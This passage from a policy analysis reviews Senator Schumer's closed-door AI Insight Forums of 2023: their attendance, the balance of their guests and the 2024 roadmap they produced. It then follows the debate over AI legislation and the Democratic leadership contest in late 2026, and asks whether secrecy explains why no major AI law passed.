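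Heinrich made a better case for learning first. He said in MeriTalk that he was still asking himself at what threshold the government should start regulating. Some uses of AI carry very little risk, and rules for them could stifle innovation, but a system that drives a car needs testing before anyone relies on it. The guests' disagreement about licensing supports him, because they disagreed about how to regulate, which a show of hands could not settle.

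Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had expected the forum to be a "nothingburger" but told reporters afterwards that she had learned a lot, according to Miller.

However, senators could learn and legislate at the same time, and the committees kept working through the fall. Whether the forums delayed a law depended partly on what Schumer, who controlled the Senate's agenda, did with the bills that were ready. Hawley was pessimistic, and told Communications Daily that Schumer had not brought any significant technology bill to the floor in two years.

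## What the forums produced, and the argument in 2026

In the September letter, Schumer offered the forums to "all Senators" as a chance to learn, but most senators seem to have attended once or not at all. More than 60 attended the first forum, and about 20 attended at least part of the second. For most of the later forums, Miller named the senators who attended besides the four organizers.

| Forum | Guests | Senators at all or part of it |
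|---|---|---|
| 1. Inaugural (September 13) | 22 | More than 60 |
| 2. Innovation (October 24) | 21 | About 20 |
| 3. Workforce (November 1) | 15 | No list |
| 4. High-impact uses (November 1) | 16 | No list |
| 5. Elections (November 8) | 18 | 11 named for the two forums that day |
| 6. Privacy and liability (November 8) | 16 | See forum 5 |
| 7. Transparency and copyright (November 29) | 19 | 5 named |
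| 8. AI risks (December 6) | 17 | 2 named |
| 9. National security (December 6) | 21 | 5 named |

Miller may have missed some senators, but that can hardly explain such a steep drop. Few Republicans came. Of the 15 senators Miller named from November 8 onward, only Bill Cassidy of Louisiana was a Republican. The others were 13 Democrats and Angus King of Maine, an independent who caucuses with them.

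The later forums had fewer famous guests and narrower topics, and senators who could not speak had little reason to sit through them. Some may have relied on their staff. Klobuchar, one of the most regular visitors, came on each of the last three days. She chaired the committee that oversees federal elections and already had two bills on AI in political advertising. Probably only a few interested senators learned much from the forums.

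Schumer opened the eighth forum by giving each of the 17 guests 30 seconds to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", the probabilities they put on a disastrous and a good outcome from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, put his p(doom) in double digits and told Miller he was encouraged that senators were discussing the subject. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, rejected the question, saying people were "deciding what's going to happen", not forecasting the weather. Besides the organizers, the only senators Miller listed as attending were Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin and Alex Padilla of California.

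### The range of guests

Schumer had also promised a broad range of guests. Fortune counted 165 appearances over the nine forums, which matches the total of Miller's lists. Schmidt, Karp, Fanning and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO's technology institute each came twice, so 161 different people attended, far more than most committees could hear on one subject in three months.

The mix of guests improved after the first forum, where current and former technology leaders made up 55 percent. Of the 108 guests at the first six forums, Miller counted 44 (41 percent) from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (in which she included unions and think tanks), and 14 from universities.

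Unions had 13 of the 127 places at the first seven forums, about a tenth. Five of the 13 were at the workforce forum, where union guests made up a third of the total. The last two forums had one labor guest each, which would bring the overall count to 15 of 165, or 9 percent.

Miller thought the national security forum was perhaps the least balanced of the nine. The guests were largely from technology and defense companies, along with two civil liberties groups and one union. Schumer put the first few questions to Schmidt, who, like most of the industry guests, wanted more government money for AI. Matthew Biggs, president of a union of professional and technical engineers, objected when companies asked the government to "make big bets on AI". He reminded them that this meant billions of taxpayers' dollars, which he said needed strict oversight.

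Russell had a different complaint about the eighth forum. He told Miller that several guests had put their p(doom) at zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest. He was a little surprised that the senators had invited them to a discussion of extreme risk. But without them, the senators would have heard mainly from people who agreed with Russell, who had himself signed an open letter that March calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. His observation about money is less useful because outsiders can't check who gave which number.

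### What the public could read

The Senate did not release a full record of the discussions, but it published the organizers' opening remarks and the guests' written statements, some of them detailed. For the sixth forum, Mackenzie Arnold of the Legal Priorities Project argued that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, should not protect companies whose AI generates the content. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, asked Congress to amend the same law, partly because it feared that liability would discourage innovation.

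But a statement written in advance doesn't show how its author answered an objection. A public hearing normally leaves a transcript and a video as well as the written testimony. For the forums, Miller had to ask the guests what happened. Several people at the fourth forum told her that Hoan Ton-That, the head of Clearview AI, got a notable amount of speaking time. They also said a labor leader countered his examples by pointing out that facial recognition had been used to watch workers and unmask protesters. Senators' questions and reactions are even harder to recover.

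The closed-door forums fell far short of the "open process" Schumer had promised in June, unless "open" only meant inviting a varied group of guests. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, complain that neither the press nor the public could assess the claims that executives made to senators. The written statements partly address this complaint because they include many of the claims, but they leave out the discussion.

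### The roadmap and the bills of 2024

The forums were supposed to "lay a foundation for action". In late November 2023, Schumer told reporters that legislation would still take "months, not days, not years", and that AI in elections would be among his highest priorities. When the last forum ended, Rounds said the committees should now take over and choose which subjects to pursue.

The four organizers published their roadmap in May 2024. It listed recommendations but contained no bill text, and its eight policy sections followed the subjects of the second through ninth forums. In each section, the senators named problems and encouraged the relevant committees to consider legislation.

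They were most specific about money, and wanted the government to raise spending on AI innovation outside defense to at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible. That figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal panel that Schmidt had chaired. Their proposals for rules were much vaguer. For example, they supported a national privacy law and wanted committees to work out when developers should have to test a model before releasing it, but they left the details of the law and the testing requirements to others.

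The main criticism of the roadmap, from Hickok and Rotenberg, is that it emphasized new funding and said little about guardrails. They add that it mentioned data centers only once. The second point is partly hindsight, since data centers were a much smaller political issue in 2024 than in 2026. The main criticism is fair because, although the senators did discuss guardrails, a committee could have followed most of their advice on the subject without writing any binding rules.

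Schumer had made innovation his "north star" in June 2023, before any of the guests had spoken, so the executives may have told him what he already believed. Industry guests at the second forum concentrated on research funding. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Miller that this seemed to resonate with Schumer, who thought of the forums as AI's version of the CHIPS and Science Act.

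Schumer argued in his defense that AI was changing too quickly for senators to rush out detailed rules, and that the committees would now write the bills. The Senate could take up whatever was ready instead of waiting for a single law covering everything. This matched what he had told the committees since June 2023, but it was a retreat from the "comprehensive AI framework" of the September letter.

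Klobuchar already had two bills. One would have required a disclaimer on political advertisements that used AI-generated images or video. The other was the ban on deceptive AI content that she had proposed with Hawley. Coons and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, also sponsored the ban, and Microsoft endorsed it. Klobuchar and John Thune also got a bill on AI innovation and accountability through committee, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

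None of these became law. Hickok and Rotenberg list four kinds of bill that failed while Schumer was Majority Leader, despite support from both parties: protections against deceptive AI in elections, transparency in political advertising, safeguards for high-risk AI systems, and protection of personal data. Schumer blamed Senate Republicans, who he said had walked away from negotiations on bipartisan AI legislation. That explanation served his interests, but he did need Republican votes to pass almost anything.

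### The return of the question in November 2026

Republicans won the Senate in 2024, and Schumer became Minority Leader. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in 2026. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centers had strongly influenced their choice. Schumer wanted to be Majority Leader again, but Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, entered the race against him on November 12, and AI became a main issue in the contest.

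On November 19, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat who had attended at least three of the forums, wrote to both candidates that the Senate was "acting too slowly" on AI. In the letter (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026), he asked for a "day-one plan" for regulation that would include outside evaluation of AI systems, measures against cyberattacks and biological threats, and clear rules for holding companies accountable. He also wanted the Senate to consider banning "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems improve themselves without people directing the work.

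Hickenlooper proposed a select committee on AI, a Senate panel set up specifically for the subject. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, had already called for one in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). The proposal addressed the same problem that had led Schumer to hold the forums, which was that AI cuts across the work of many committees. But Hickenlooper wanted the new committee to put a "brighter, constant spotlight on AI", whereas the forums had met behind closed doors and stopped after three months. The day after his letter, Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were debating how best to set up guardrails quickly.

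Van Hollen held a news conference on AI on the day of Hickenlooper's letter. He said "the Senate moves like a glacier" compared with the "rushing stream" of AI's risks. According to Popli (2026), in *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*, he also wanted to change congressional procedures so that powerful companies could no longer block bills they disliked.

Van Hollen then answered Hickenlooper with a three-part plan, described in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026). He would move bipartisan bills on safety, affordability and national security through the Senate, create a bipartisan joint committee on AI, and have the existing committees oversee the industry more closely. The bills would require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and make developers liable for the risks they created. He also wanted to revive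 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science and technology until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Such an office could give senators regular expert advice that would not depend on a leader's choice of guests.

A spokesperson for Schumer told Giella that the senator had been working for months with the incoming Democratic committee chairs and other caucus members on an AI agenda that would "hit the ground running" in January. The spokesperson said Senate Democrats would deliver "comprehensive legislation" on the risks to national security, workers and consumers while keeping America ahead. Much of this repeated what Schumer had said in 2023, including the promise of a comprehensive law. The main difference was that Schumer now said he was preparing the legislation with the chairs from the start, instead of asking them to wait for the forums' results.

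Schumer still wanted some sessions to be private. In September 2026, he asked the Trump administration to give all senators a classified briefing on its testing of powerful models, limits on technology transfers to China and preparations for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). Secrecy is easier to justify for this briefing than for most of the forums, because officials can't discuss intelligence in public.

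Hickok and Rotenberg published their article on November 30, the day before the leadership vote. Both are at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had protested the senators-only briefings in June 2023. They call Schumer's decision to do much of the Senate's AI work in private "a consequential mistake". They think working in private contributed to the bills' failure because, without public hearings, the press and the public did not understand the proposals well or see why Congress needed to act.

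Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader the next day. The vote was 38 to 12, according to two sources cited in ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). They voted by secret ballot behind closed doors, as MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026) reported. The result is little evidence of what they thought of the forums. MPR News described a contest about Schumer's long tenure, younger senators' chances of promotion and who deserved credit for the election victory, and some senators were negotiating for committee seats.

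### Federal AI legislation in late 2026

By August 2026, no federal AI framework had advanced out of committee in the current Congress, according to The Sentinel's *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* (2026). A House bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would require large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and would override state laws on AI development for three years. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced AI and were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill. Thune, by then Majority Leader, was working on a new bill with Klobuchar. In mid-September, Roll Call found that no bill seemed to have enough support. Later that month, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026)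 reported that the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs. After the election, Democrats planned bills on independent testing, companies' liability and the cost of powering data centers, but Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) described them as unlikely to become law while Donald Trump was president.

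### Did closed doors prevent a law?

Hickok and Rotenberg are right that no major AI law followed the forums, but they offer little evidence that secrecy was one of the reasons. Their claim that there were no public hearings is too strong. Senate committees had held about a dozen on AI by the week of the first forum, and Hickok herself had testified at a House hearing in March 2023. They could argue more narrowly that Schumer closed the meetings the public was most likely to watch, since the forums had the most famous guests and attracted the most attention.

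The next two years also weaken Hickok and Rotenberg's explanation without refuting it. If public ignorance held back the bills in 2024, growing public concern should have helped them afterwards. Hickok and Rotenberg cite Pew surveys in which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in June 2026. Congress still did not pass the guardrails they wanted. Trump's opposition explains much of that. He called the danger a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. But in 2024 the president was Joe Biden, who had issued his own executive order on AI safety, so public pressure might have achieved more then.

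Privacy is a better test, because Congress had failed to pass a general privacy law long before the forums. In 2022, a House committee approved a privacy bill by a large bipartisan majority, but it did not become law. Schumer's closed-door forums can't explain that failure, and the same causes may well have stopped the privacy bills of 2024 too.

Party politics is a simpler explanation for the other bills. Democrats' narrow Senate majority was well short of 60 votes, and Republicans controlled the House. Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold at most 56 seats in the new Senate, which would still be too few.

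Interest groups also disagreed once the discussion turned to actual bills. At the seventh forum, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported a draft bill to protect people's voices and likenesses from unauthorized digital copies. The Motion Picture Association wanted stronger free speech protections before it would support the bill. Before that forum, Young said he had heard less disagreement over the role of government than he had expected. He was probably hearing agreement on general aims, which is easier to reach than agreement on the text of a law.

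The forums may have done more harm through delay than through secrecy. The last one ended in December 2023, and the roadmap came out five months later. That left the committees less than eight months, most of them during a presidential campaign, before the Congress ended and its unfinished bills expired. Opening the forums to the public on the same schedule would not have given the committees more time.
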